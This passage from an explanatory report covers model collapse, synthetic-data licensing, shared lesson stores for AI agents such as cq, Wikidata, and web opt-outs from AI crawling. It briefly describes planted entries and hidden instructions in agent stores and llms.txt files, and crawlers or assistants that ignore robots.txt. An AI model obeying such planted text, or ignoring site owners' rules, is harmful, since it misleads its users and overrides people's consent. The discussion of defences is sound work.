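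In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers usually keep their old data. They trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, the loss on test stories rose from one model to the next. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed level or fell. Performance still declined with a growing dataset made entirely of synthetic stories, so having more data does not explain the difference.

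They also analysed a much simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The error after *n* generations, as a multiple of the first model's error, depends on what each new model trains on.

| Training data for each new model | Error after *n* generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| The latest synthetic data, always the same amount | *n* | 100 |
| The latest synthetic data, in growing amounts | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* | 5.2 |
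| The original data and all synthetic data so far | At most 1 + 1/2² + … + 1/*n*² | At most 1.6 |

When data accumulates, the newest batch is only 1/*i* of the dataset in generation *i*. Its random errors therefore shift the result by 1/*i* as much and add 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. These 1/*i*² factors add up to less than 1.65, however many generations follow.

The language experiment is less reassuring than the formula. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" children's stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed starting dataset, not of human writing. The largest language model tested had only 125 million parameters. In an experiment with pictures of faces, quality declined slowly even when the original pictures stayed in the dataset, and details such as glasses disappeared.

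Later research disagrees about how much the original data protects against collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work arguing that accumulation only delays the decline and that each round may need new real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) warns that accumulating too much synthetic data can produce a worse model than using the real data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse.

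Researchers disagree partly because they define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that grows without limit. Other researchers also use it when a model's error stays bounded but the model ends up somewhat worse than one trained on real data.

The basic versions of these experiments also skip selecting the best output, which developers normally do. If a program runs the code that a model writes and keeps only what passes the tests, the tests add information that the model did not have. This makes runaway collapse unlikely for well-checked code and maths. The danger is greater for prose, where no simple test can show whether a model has left out an unusual fact. It also grows as AI-written text fills public archives and makes original data harder to identify, so an archive of web pages from before 2022 should keep its value.

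### Does synthetic data replace the text it comes from?

Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks for training agents, and their results suggest that synthetic data helps developers get more use out of open material but does not replace it. Two of the top four sources were sets of questions people wrote on Stack Exchange, one about everyday computing and the other about the cryptocurrency Tezos. The top source, SWE-Smith, is synthetic but starts from real open-source programs.

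The Tezos forum supplied only 997 questions. Having a model rewrite the tasks gave no reliable benefit in training sets of 10,000 examples, but it did in larger ones. When the researchers expanded the training set from 31,600 to 100,000 examples by recording more attempts at the same tasks, scores hardly changed. When they instead had a model turn the 997 questions into more than 21,000 versions, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points on a sample of SWE-bench Verified and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The new versions contained no new underlying problems, so the gain still depended on the 997 questions people had asked in public.

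A developer who can download a good open-weight model needs less open text, because the model has already been trained on a large corpus and can write new training examples. Most open reasoning and agent data was made this way. But those examples will reflect the gaps in somebody else's undisclosed data. A model trained on little text about Danish place names will not write useful exercises about them. No model can report an event that is in neither its training data nor anything it has looked up, so new facts have to come from people, instruments or experiments.

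### Can anyone put an open licence on a model's output?

A developer needs the right to publish synthetic data under an open licence, and may face several obstacles. One is that copyright in the United States requires a human author, so text that a model wrote alone may have no copyright. Anyone could then copy it, but the developer might be unable to enforce a licence that requires attribution.

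OpenAI's and Anthropic's contract terms forbid customers from using model output to develop competing models. The terms bind the customer who agreed to them, but it is less clear whether they bind someone else who later downloads the data. Ai2 publishes the Tülu 3 data under the ODC-By license, but warns that some parts are for non-commercial use only and that separate terms govern output from other companies' models.

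The output may also copy protected text. A model's new solution to an equation carries little risk, but a close paraphrase of one newspaper article may count as an adaptation that needs the publisher's permission. The Common Pile excludes text from models trained on unlicensed material, which avoids the question but rules out the output of almost every strong model.

Developers can at least avoid the contractual problem by using a model whose licence allows training on its output, and they may lose nothing in quality. Raoof and colleagues compared five models as sources of recorded attempts at tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex performed best on the tasks but produced the least useful training data. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model that its Chinese developer released under the permissive MIT licence, produced the most useful data.

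## How can open data give people and AI agents a shared context?

A model can learn facts from open data during training, or read the data when it needs it. People and other models can open the same source, which gives them all a shared context if each knows that the others can consult it.

In experiments published in 2026, agents that pooled their lessons did somewhat better, mainly on tasks where they had no experience of their own. Each experiment ran inside one team's system. Nobody has yet published a measurement of an open store that unrelated organisations both write to and read from.

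### Facts in the weights and facts on the page

A model stores what it learned in training across billions of numbers called weights, so a developer cannot easily find and correct one outdated fact. The weights also stop changing when training ends. If a company changes its software in June, a model that finished training in March will keep writing code for the old version. Retraining may not fully fix this, because web pages about the old version can outnumber those about the new one for years.

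When an agent looks something up, it copies text from a document into its context, the material the model reads before it answers. An editor can correct the document in a minute, and every agent that opens it afterwards gets the correction. An agent can also tell its user where the fact came from. But each lookup uses extra tokens, and the agent has to find the right document and read it correctly.

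Some facts never reach a model's weights. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) gives the example of programming languages that a company uses only internally. Public training data may contain nothing about them, so an agent has to learn from the company's own files and from earlier work.

### Why both agents need the same version

Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A small game shows why this matters. Delivery agents A and B, from different companies, must meet at the east or west bay of a depot to hand over a parcel. Either bay works as long as both agents choose it. Each cell gives A's points, then B's.

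| | B goes east | B goes west |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes east** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes west** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Suppose two agents must meet for a handover at a depot that has just moved handovers from the east bay to the west. Agent A has the new notice and goes west, but Agent B has last month's notice and goes east, so the handover fails even though each acts sensibly on its own information. If each agent independently has a 90% chance of holding the new notice, and otherwise holds the old one, they choose the same bay only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

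Sending the notice to both agents does not fully solve the problem. Suppose both have it, but A thinks there is only a 40% chance that B has it and expects B to go east without it. A expects 4 points from going west and 6 from going east, so it goes east. B assumes that A is up to date and goes west. They fail even though both know the fact, because A does not know that B knows it.

A public notice that both agents check just before leaving solves this problem, provided each knows that the other checks it. Two companies could also share a private record, but 100 companies would need 4,950 such records, one for each pair. A single public record would serve them all, including companies that have never dealt with each other.

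### How cq works

In March 2026, Mozilla.ai, a company that Mozilla founded, released cq, a prototype of such a record for AI agents. Wilson (2026), in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, compares it to Stack Overflow, the once-busy site where programmers answer each other's questions, except that agents write the entries for other agents.

Each entry in cq, called a knowledge unit, has a short summary, a fuller explanation, an action to take, tags for the tools it concerns, and a record of who proposed, approved and confirmed it. Wilson's example is a warning that the payment company Stripe reports success even when it has rejected a request for coming too soon after others. The recommended action is to check every reply for an error message. Wilson's figures for this example, including 847 confirmations and about 12,000 tokens saved, are illustrations, not measurements.

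The full design works as follows:

1. Before unfamiliar work, an agent sends a query with tags such as "api", "payments" and "stripe".
2. The system searches the agent's own local store, then its organisation's store, then a global commons open to everyone.
3. The agent uses what it finds. Afterwards it confirms the unit, or flags it as wrong or out of date.
4. If the agent discovers something new, it proposes a unit, which starts with a confidence of 0.5.
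5. A person reviews the unit before it enters the organisation's store.
6. If the lesson seems useful to outsiders, the agent removes the company's private details and nominates it for the global commons, where another person reviews it. The organisation keeps its own copy whatever the outcome.

Reviewers of the global commons can also merge nominations. In another of Wilson's examples, three companies each notice that payment services sometimes send the same message more than once. A reviewer combines their reports into one general rule to store each message's identification number and ignore repeats. Confidence in a unit also declines gradually if no agent confirms the unit for 90 days.

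A developer's note on the prototype's code, titled simply *cq*, gives the formula that ranks the search results:

score = (0.7 × tag overlap + 0.15 × language match + 0.15 × framework match) × confidence

Tag overlap is the number of tags that the query and the unit share, divided by the number of distinct tags across both. If each has three tags and two are the same, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. If the programming language also matches but the framework does not, a new unit with a confidence of 0.5 scores (0.35 + 0.15) × 0.5 = 0.25. At a confidence of 0.9, it would score 0.45.

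### Planted entries, and what is running

A company could abuse an open store by, for instance, planting instructions for agents to always use its product. An organisation can vouch for its own agents, but the people running a public store have to weigh reports from strangers. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) treats this as a task for reputation systems like those that rate online sellers.

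The design of cq therefore gives more weight to the independence of confirmations than to their number. Three agents from three organisations count for more than 800 from two. According to *Architecture*, Mozilla.ai's technical description, each confirmation also records the agent's model family, since agents with the same model may make the same mistake. Automatic filters look for hidden instructions and personal data, and an alarm goes off if one contributor supplies an unusually large share of the entries on a subject.

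Wilson is wary of making contributors put down a deposit that they lose if an entry proves bad, because a rich company could treat the lost deposits as an advertising cost. He also admits that human reviewers cannot reproduce the conditions in which an agent learned something, and can judge only whether a unit looks correct, general and safe.

Much of this does not exist yet. According to the note on the code, the local store, organisation store and human review worked in March 2026, but no filter or reputation system ran when an agent proposed a unit. Mozilla.ai has since launched a hosted service, which it describes in *cq exchange*.

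| Part of cq | Status |
|---|---|
| Local store, and an organisation store with human review | Working in the March 2026 prototype |
| Hosted private store for one person's agents | Running |
| Global commons that any agent can query | Running, but only Mozilla.ai adds entries |
| Outside nominations to the global commons | In development |
| Hosted stores for organisations | In development |
| Filters, contributor identity and reputation | In the design, but missing from the March 2026 code |
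| Proof that a lesson is valid without revealing private details | Designed but not built |

The global commons is a public good supplied by one company, and agents do not yet use it to share lessons with strangers. Wilson expects some companies to hold back lessons that would help competitors, but he cites Linux, the free operating system that rivals build together, as a reason to think many would contribute anyway. Once an agent has solved a problem, writing down the answer takes little effort. Human review is most likely to suffer from free-riding, because it takes people's time and benefits everyone equally.

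Agents may also fail to contribute because they don't notice that a lesson is worth sharing. Dhanyamraju and Raghav criticize cq for this and describe an alternative at SAP, the German software company where they work. When a coding agent finishes a task, a script checks whether the agent has changed its notes and, if so, asks the programmer for permission to submit the changes. By 22 July 2026, the system had processed 900 submissions. Just over half contained something new and usable, and these produced 1,144 entries. SAP is still evaluating whether the entries help, and only authenticated staff can read or write them.

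### What a shared lesson saves

*cq*, Mozilla.ai's launch post, makes the economic case. Agents everywhere run into the same faults, and each one spends tokens on failed attempts before it finds the same answer. Sharing the answer pays if this saving exceeds the cost of looking things up, checking them and sometimes being misled. The expected gain per task, in tokens, is

*h* [(1 − *w*)*s* − *c* − *wd*] − *q*

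where *q* is the cost of a lookup, *h* is the chance that it finds a relevant lesson, *c* is the cost of checking the lesson, and *w* is the chance that the lesson is wrong and the check misses it. A correct lesson saves *s* tokens and a wrong one wastes *d*.

Suppose agents look for lessons before 100,000 tasks. They find one 5% of the time, and 4% of the lessons they find are wrong. These numbers are invented.

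| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 4,800 correct lessons save 10,000 each | +48 million |
| 100,000 lookups cost 200 each | −20 million |
| 5,000 checks cost 1,000 each | −5 million |
| 200 wrong lessons waste 30,000 each | −6 million |
| **Net saving** | **+17 million** |

The saving disappears if more than 12.5% of the lessons are wrong, or if fewer than 2.7% of lookups find anything. Lookups add the most overhead because agents do them on every task, so it makes sense that cq tells agents to search only before unfamiliar work.

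At $5 per million tokens, 17 million tokens cost $85, which would pay a reviewer for about two hours at $40 an hour. A shared store with careful human review therefore needs entries that a great many agents will use, unless it also saves programmers a lot of waiting.

### What experiments have found

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sharing lessons between the agents of 20 simulated users. Each agent could use lessons from earlier tasks to choose the right action on recorded web pages. With each of four models, adding other users' lessons to an agent's own raised the share of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points.

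Sharing lessons helped most when agents had no experience of their own with a website. When Hu and colleagues tested this with one of the models, sharing added 4.10 points if agents never had such experience, 1.30 if they had it about half the time, and nothing if they almost always had it. Replacing human demonstrations with agents' own recorded attempts lowered scores by 5.9 points for agents that shared lessons and by 1.5 for those using only their own lessons. The shared lessons were usually about the same site the agent was visiting, so mistakes in them probably did more harm.

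A smaller store can also work better. In a coding test, Hu and colleagues compared a store in which a language model revised and removed old lessons with one that only added new ones. The first held at most a few dozen lessons and the second more than 460, but agents using the first scored 1.2 to 6.6 points higher. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, also cites evidence that the quality of stored experience matters more than the amount.

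*Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) reports an experiment with questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Ten agents that shared their experience reached a success rate of 62% after 50 questions each. A lone agent needed 500 questions to reach the same rate. Both cases took 500 questions in total, so sharing let each agent learn ten times faster but didn't reduce the total experience needed.

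Lessons can carry over between systems. *EpiCon* (2026) tested agents on eleven benchmarks with a store of lessons that another system had built. The average score rose by 3.2 points when the two systems used different models, and by 4.2 when they used different software around the model. *MemCo* (2026) cautions that when agents work in different environments, a lesson's value depends on where the receiving agent is and what it has to decide.

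In a related practice, many programmers write context files that tell coding agents about a project, but the evidence on these files is discouraging. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that they did not generally help agents complete more tasks and made the agents over 20% more expensive to run. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no improvement in correctness on three Python projects, although it could have missed a gain smaller than 10 to 15 points. One way of supplying the context did reduce wasted test runs.

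These files describe a single project, so they are only indirect evidence about a shared store. Gloaguen found that agents followed specific instructions well but got no help from general overviews of a project. That suggests short lessons about particular faults, as in cq, are more likely to help than general background.

### Public facts that machines can read

Open data can also give agents a shared set of ordinary facts. Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, contains more than 100 million items that volunteers maintain. It stores a fact as an item, a property and a value, such as a city, its population and a number. An editor can add a date and a source. Anyone may reuse the data for any purpose.

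Google's Data Commons does something similar for statistics from census offices, United Nations agencies and other public bodies. It gives each place or measure one name across all these sources, so an agent can ask for a county's unemployment rate without knowing which office publishes it. In 2025, both projects added services that let AI agents query them directly.

In a 2024 test, Google trained two of its Gemma models to query Data Commons whenever they wrote a statistic. The share of their statistics that were correct rose from 5–17% to about 58%. Newer models would probably be more accurate without Data Commons, so they may gain less from it.

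Many government datasets are open but hard to use. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *New Field Guide* (2026) describes lessons from pilots with public agencies in Brazil and Uruguay. In the pilots, people could ask questions in plain language and trace each answer back to the original record. The foundation recommends separating facts from interpretation and checking the AI's arithmetic.

*Traceable AI Answers for Public Data* (Thaimai, 2026) reports that the partners valued this but that the Uruguayan agency worried about how many tokens it would use. An agent also needs clear definitions, as well as access, to avoid misreading the data. A column headed "amount", for example, might mean money that a government has promised or money it has paid. Thaimai gives the partners' impressions but no accuracy figures. *Testing a Knowledge Library for AI Agents* (Downes, 2026) noted in October that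 Renaissance Philanthropy is piloting an index of learning research for AI agents, but there are no results from it yet.

Website owners have tried a simpler approach. In September 2024, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that each site publish a file called llms.txt, with a short summary of the site and links to its most important pages. Unlike robots.txt, it doesn't set rules about what is allowed. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 files with this name or the name of a longer version. A plugin had generated two thirds of them, only half followed the proposed structure, and a few contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI models.

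Common Crawl sampled addresses for llms.txt files, and about 12% returned any text. Common Crawl also cites a study of 137,210 sites by Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. The study found that 97% of the files had received no requests. Publishing an llms.txt file gives agents no shared context if they never open it.

### An open record of claims and disputes

Wikidata and Data Commons work best for facts that fit in a table. People also need to coordinate on disputed questions, such as whether a chemical is safe or a policy works. Supporters of a "full epistemic stack" want an open record that covers these too. It would store each observation with who made it and how, and link each claim to its evidence and the arguments against it. Readers, or the software they use, would decide which sources to trust, since the record would contain no verdict on who is right.

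Few people would trace a news story back through its sources, but an AI assistant could do so routinely. Supporters hope it would become common knowledge that everyone's assistant checks sources, which would make misleading people riskier and honesty more rewarding.

*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how part of this shared context could work. Software would split a document into separate claims and trace each claim's citations back to the original data. It would score the reliability of every link in the chain, checking for sources that only cite each other. A public database would store the results, and anyone could endorse or dispute a link.

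Forethought roughly estimates that having an AI check whether a social media post needs a corrective note, and write one if so, would cost 1 to 10 cents. That is too much for each reader to pay for every post. But the note is non-rival, so an open database could spread the cost over everyone who reads the post. With 1,000 readers, even 10 cents comes to a hundredth of a cent each.

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to tracing claims but warns that errors could accumulate. Software that judges each link correctly 95% of the time would get all five links in a chain right only 77% of the time.

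Getting people to use the system may be harder than building it. Forethought notes that such tools are most valuable when many people use them, but most people do not care enough to seek them out. A half-finished record may be of little use to anyone, which makes it hard to learn from early users. Supporters of the epistemic stack also think uptake is probably the biggest challenge, and they acknowledge that many similar projects in the past achieved very little.

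Forethought suggests building the tools into websites that people already use, or making them for experts. Weather satellites improve everyone's forecasts even though hardly anyone looks at their data.

### When everyone relies on one source

If 100 agents each consult a different source and each source has a 5% chance of being wrong, about five agents will be wrong, and comparing their answers will probably reveal the errors. If all 100 rely on one source with the same 5% chance, there is a 5% chance that they all give the same wrong answer. The average number of errors is the same, but comparing answers would not reveal them. In the depot game, a mistaken public notice could send both vans to a closed bay.

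A correction also reaches everyone, but it may come late. Dhanyamraju and Raghav warn that an entry can be incorrect without looking suspicious and mislead agents until enough of them complain. At SAP, part of an entry's trust score comes from votes:

*B* = (*vR* + *mC*)/(*v* + *m*)

Here *v* is the number of votes, *R* is the share that are positive, *C* is a starting value and *m* is the weight given to it. If *C* is 0.5 and *m* is 10, two positive votes raise the score only to 0.58, and two negative votes lower it only to 0.42. This prevents a few dishonest users from raising a bad entry's score much, but it also prevents honest users from lowering it quickly.

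Wilson also lists uniformity among the risks of cq. If every agent adopts the first workaround that succeeds, they may never find a better one. Experiments by Hu and colleagues show how easily one user's choices can spread to others. When agents could see other users' preferences, some applied them to the wrong person, even though the researchers had labelled each preference with its owner and told the agents not to do this. A store can reduce this risk by leaving out matters of taste and by keeping entries that contradict each other, as the design of cq allows.

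Whoever edits a shared source also gains power over everyone who relies on it. Wikidata can record two countries for a disputed territory, but editors may mark one as preferred, and software that requests only the preferred value won't show the other. Wilson leaves open how cq would choose its reviewers and settle disputes between them. Openness offers some protection, because dissatisfied users can copy the data and start a rival version. But if half the agents switch to it, the two groups are again working from different versions of the facts.

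## Does AI use wear down the open sources it depends on?

AI has reduced contributions to at least one large open data source, the programmers' site Stack Overflow, and raised costs at another, Wikipedia. Copying a website's data leaves the original intact, but the site also depends on a limited supply of people willing to write for it, visitors who support it and servers that deliver its pages. Many of the sites with the most valuable text now refuse AI crawlers.

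When contributions fall, an open source gets worse slowly, as its content goes out of date. Suppose a site has a million correct answers, a tenth of them become outdated each year, and users add 100,000 new ones. The number of correct answers stays at a million. If users start adding only 10,000 a year, the number after *t* years is

100,000 + 900,000 × 0.9^*t*

or about 630,000 after five years. These numbers are invented. Developers can still download every old answer, but fewer of the answers are right.

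### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers asked more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow at its peak in 2014 and 3,862 in December 2025, a fall of about 98%. The German technology site heise attributes these figures to Mozilla in *Mozilla cq*, its report on the shared store for AI agents.

AI did not cause all of this decline. The monthly number of new questions had already fallen by roughly half when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then the site had answers to most common questions, its moderators were closing many new ones as duplicates, and programmers had other places to ask.

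In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs separated ChatGPT's effect from these other causes. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was about 25% lower than the comparison sites' trends implied. The true effect may be larger, because some people on the comparison sites were using ChatGPT too.

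Both beginners and experienced users posted less, and the votes on new posts showed no clear change in quality. If ChatGPT had replaced only simple or repeated questions, the average quality of the remaining posts should have risen.

The study covers only the start of the decline. If the site still received about 100,000 questions a month in late 2022, a 25% cut would leave 75,000. The number then fell by another 95%, probably in large part because models improved. The decline can also reinforce itself, because experts stop visiting when there are few interesting questions, and people then stop asking because nobody answers.

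*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found no comparable early drop in Reddit's programming groups. It suggests that social ties kept people there, which would make AI most damaging to sites that people visit only for an answer.

Programmers now ask chatbots many of their questions. Anyone could read an exchange on Stack Overflow, but a chatbot conversation is stored in one company's logs. That company may be able to train on it, but competitors and university researchers cannot. AI developers who train only on openly licensed text have the most to lose, because they rely heavily on posts from Stack Overflow and its sister sites.

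### Readers and crawlers at Wikipedia

Wikipedia's losses are much smaller. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs it, reported that people had viewed about 8% fewer pages in recent months than in the same months of 2024. The foundation had just improved its method for excluding bots, some of which had been passing as people. It attributed the decline to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text, and to young people's preference for video, so AI's share is unknown.

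Wikipedia recruits its editors and donors from its readers, so if it loses readers, it could eventually lose editors and donors too. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found early signs of this. After ChatGPT's release, new and popular articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject lost more views and edits than new and popular articles that did not.

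Crawlers add a direct cost. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, and it attributed most of the growth to programs collecting material for AI. Bots accounted for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive requests.

Bots cost Wikipedia more to serve than human readers do because they also request pages that hardly anyone opens. Wikipedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, who mostly want the same few pages at any one time. The rarely opened pages have to come from the main data centre, which costs more.

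Developers could avoid most of this load by sharing copies. A site crawled by 30 developers has to deliver every page 30 times, but it would deliver each page only once if Common Crawl visited and the developers downloaded its archive from Amazon's servers. Wikimedia also publishes complete copies of Wikipedia's text for download and sells companies a faster feed. *Policy Review*'s *Mining the commons* accepts that Wikipedia needs money but warns that relying on a few AI firms for it would give them influence over how Wikipedia is run.

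### How much of the web has opted out?

For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large audit of opt-outs over time. They examined old copies of the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 sites whose pages are in the C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma corpora. They counted text as restricted if its site fully blocked at least one crawler run by a major AI developer, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive.

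The restricted share of the three corpora rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. For the sites that supply the most text, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. The increase began just after OpenAI and Google announced names that websites could use to block their AI crawlers. Terms of service restricted the use of about half of each corpus, but most crawlers ignore them.

Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt files would restrict another 2–4% of the text by April 2025. That forecast fits the 8% of FineWeb-Edu that Fan and colleagues had to remove to respect opt-outs in January 2025.

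A much larger survey produced lower figures. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million working Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026. Of these, 1.3% had opted out of AI training, ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

| What the figure counts | Date | Share restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the sites that supply the most (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | 20–33% |
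| All text in the three corpora (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | 5–7% |
| The 2,000 sites that supply the most text (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | 26.5% |
| A random sample of sites in the corpora (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | 3.4% |
| Listed sites in five countries (Lawenda) | October 2026 | 0.70–3.82% |
| A random sample of Slovak sites (Lawenda) | October 2026 | 4.30% |

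The headline figures differ mainly because Longpre and colleagues counted text and Lawenda counted sites. For example, if the 20 largest of 1,000 sites hold a fifth of all the text, and five of them opt out along with 15 small sites, then 2% of the sites have opted out but they hold about 6% of the text. When Longpre and colleagues counted a random sample of sites, their figure was 3.4%, which is within Lawenda's range.

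Large sites opt out far more often than small ones in both studies. Lawenda found that sites on a list of the world's most popular websites were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as other sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31.3% had opted out.

Lawenda's main figures are also somewhat too low because they come from lists of sites that Common Crawl had visited, which rarely include sites that block it. To measure the error, Lawenda drew a random sample from the official register of Slovak web addresses. In that sample, 4.30% of working sites had opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

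Websites' rush to opt out of AI crawling may have slowed. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites a study of popular sites that found a surge in rules for AI crawlers followed by slower growth. A small but growing number of sites explicitly allow the crawlers.

### Opt-outs that site owners did not choose

Many site owners never write a robots.txt file, because the company that runs their online shop or hosts their site writes it for them. Lawenda calls this delegated consent. Defaults set by such companies account for 78% of opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, but only 15–20% in the other three countries.

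Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs come from Shoptet, which provides software for online shops. Its default settings allow search engines to use a shop's pages but refuse AI training. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 shops' files. In 23 of them, the refusal first appeared between early August and mid-September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet released it to all its customers at once. Without this default, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84% instead of 3.82%, assuming that none of Shoptet's shops would have opted out on their own.

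Few site owners change the default opt-out setting. An opt-out that is on by default is active on 60–95% of a company's sites, while one that owners must switch on is active on at most 2.1%. Low opt-out rates elsewhere are therefore not evidence that most owners are happy for developers to train on their pages.

Owners who write their own rules can also get them wrong. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web" but not ClaudeBot, Anthropic's actual crawler. Anthropic said the first two names were not its own.

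Delegated consent matters most in languages with little text. A single setting at Shoptet affects thousands of Czech and Slovak sites, although much of their content is product descriptions, which are probably less useful for training than news or books.

### Do reliable sources block more than unreliable ones?

News sites opt out of AI crawling more than almost any other kind of site, and reliable news sites do so most. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler.

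The blocking rate among reputable sites rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% four months later. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6% in September 2023 to 9.2% in May 2025. Popularity does not fully explain the difference. The two groups blocked at similar rates among the world's roughly 10,000 most visited sites, but among less visited sites, the reputable ones blocked far more.

A developer who obeys robots.txt might therefore collect a larger share of false claims. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine training data, so they cannot say whether this has happened. Developers filter their text for quality and can buy news directly. Fan and colleagues' small model also did no worse on political claims when trained without news sites.

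The difference in what crawlers can reach is also smaller than the gap in robots.txt, because a site can refuse a crawler's requests without saying so in the file. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by sending requests under the names of AI crawlers. They found that 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused requests sent as ClaudeBot. For requests sent as Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%.

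### Do crawlers obey?

A robots.txt file is only a request. To see whether AI crawlers comply, researchers set up two websites for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), one that banned all crawlers and one that banned AI crawlers by name. They waited six months for crawlers to arrive. They also asked AI assistants, including 23 built by outside developers, to fetch the pages.

The large companies' crawlers mostly obeyed, but many of the smaller assistants did not. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite other research in which AI bots complied only moderately. Some apparent violations in that research came from impostors, since any program can use the name ClaudeBot.

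*Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) quotes a worse figure from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, which reports that 30% of all scraping breaks explicit robots.txt rules. TollBit benefits if publishers worry about scraping, but its figure is compatible with the other figures because it counts requests. A few crawlers that ignore the rules and make many requests could account for the 30% even if most crawlers follow them.

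Publishers react to reports of bad behaviour. In June 2024, journalists reported that the AI search company Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt. The next month, 26 of the reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tracked went from giving Perplexity's crawler partial access to banning it completely.

### Extractive and defensive enclosure

Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who work for the advocacy groups Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, describe two ways the web is being closed off. In "extractive enclosure", powerful technology companies treat human knowledge as free raw material and try to keep the benefits to themselves. In "defensive enclosure", writers and publishers restrict access because they feel exploited. Publishers used to let search engines copy their pages in exchange for readers, but AI companies now take many more pages for each reader they send.

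Macpherson and Tumadóttir give exclusive licensing contracts as an example of extractive enclosure. The best-known deals are not strictly exclusive. Reddit, for example, reportedly receives about $60 million a year from Google but has also licensed its posts to OpenAI. Such deals encourage publishers to produce more but exclude everyone who cannot afford them, as Celera's contracts for gene data did. In 2024 Reddit began blocking crawlers whose operators had not accepted its terms, and search engines such as Bing stopped showing new Reddit posts.

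Defensive enclosure also affects people unconnected to AI companies. The Living Library lists legal, technical and financial examples. Some open-access publishers now recommend licences that forbid commercial use and adaptation, which makes the work harder for others to build on. News publishers' defences against bots hinder archivists, and the social network X began charging for data that researchers had used for free. The writer Molly White warns that creators who respond to AI with paywalls and restrictive licences could destroy the commons they set out to build.

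Publishers block non-profit organisations as well as AI companies. Longpre and colleagues found that, of the sites that blocked at least one of the organisations they tracked, 83% blocked Common Crawl and 32% blocked the Internet Archive.

### The publishers' dispute with Common Crawl

Publishers can stop Common Crawl from making new copies by blocking its crawler, but Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* reports that anyone can still download the old ones. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade body, therefore wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that they included CNN, NBC and USA Today, and that they wanted Common Crawl to honour their requests to remove content from its archive.

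In June a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a formal legal demand to stop collecting and sharing its members' protected content and to delete what Common Crawl already held (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Digital Content Next argues that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so Common Crawl should have asked permission first. It also accuses Common Crawl of helping AI companies build products that compete with the publishers.

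Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, declined to comment on the letter. He told a Common Crawl forum that week that the organisation was working on standards that would let websites state how others may use their content. Publishers would still have to opt out, which is what the letter objects to.

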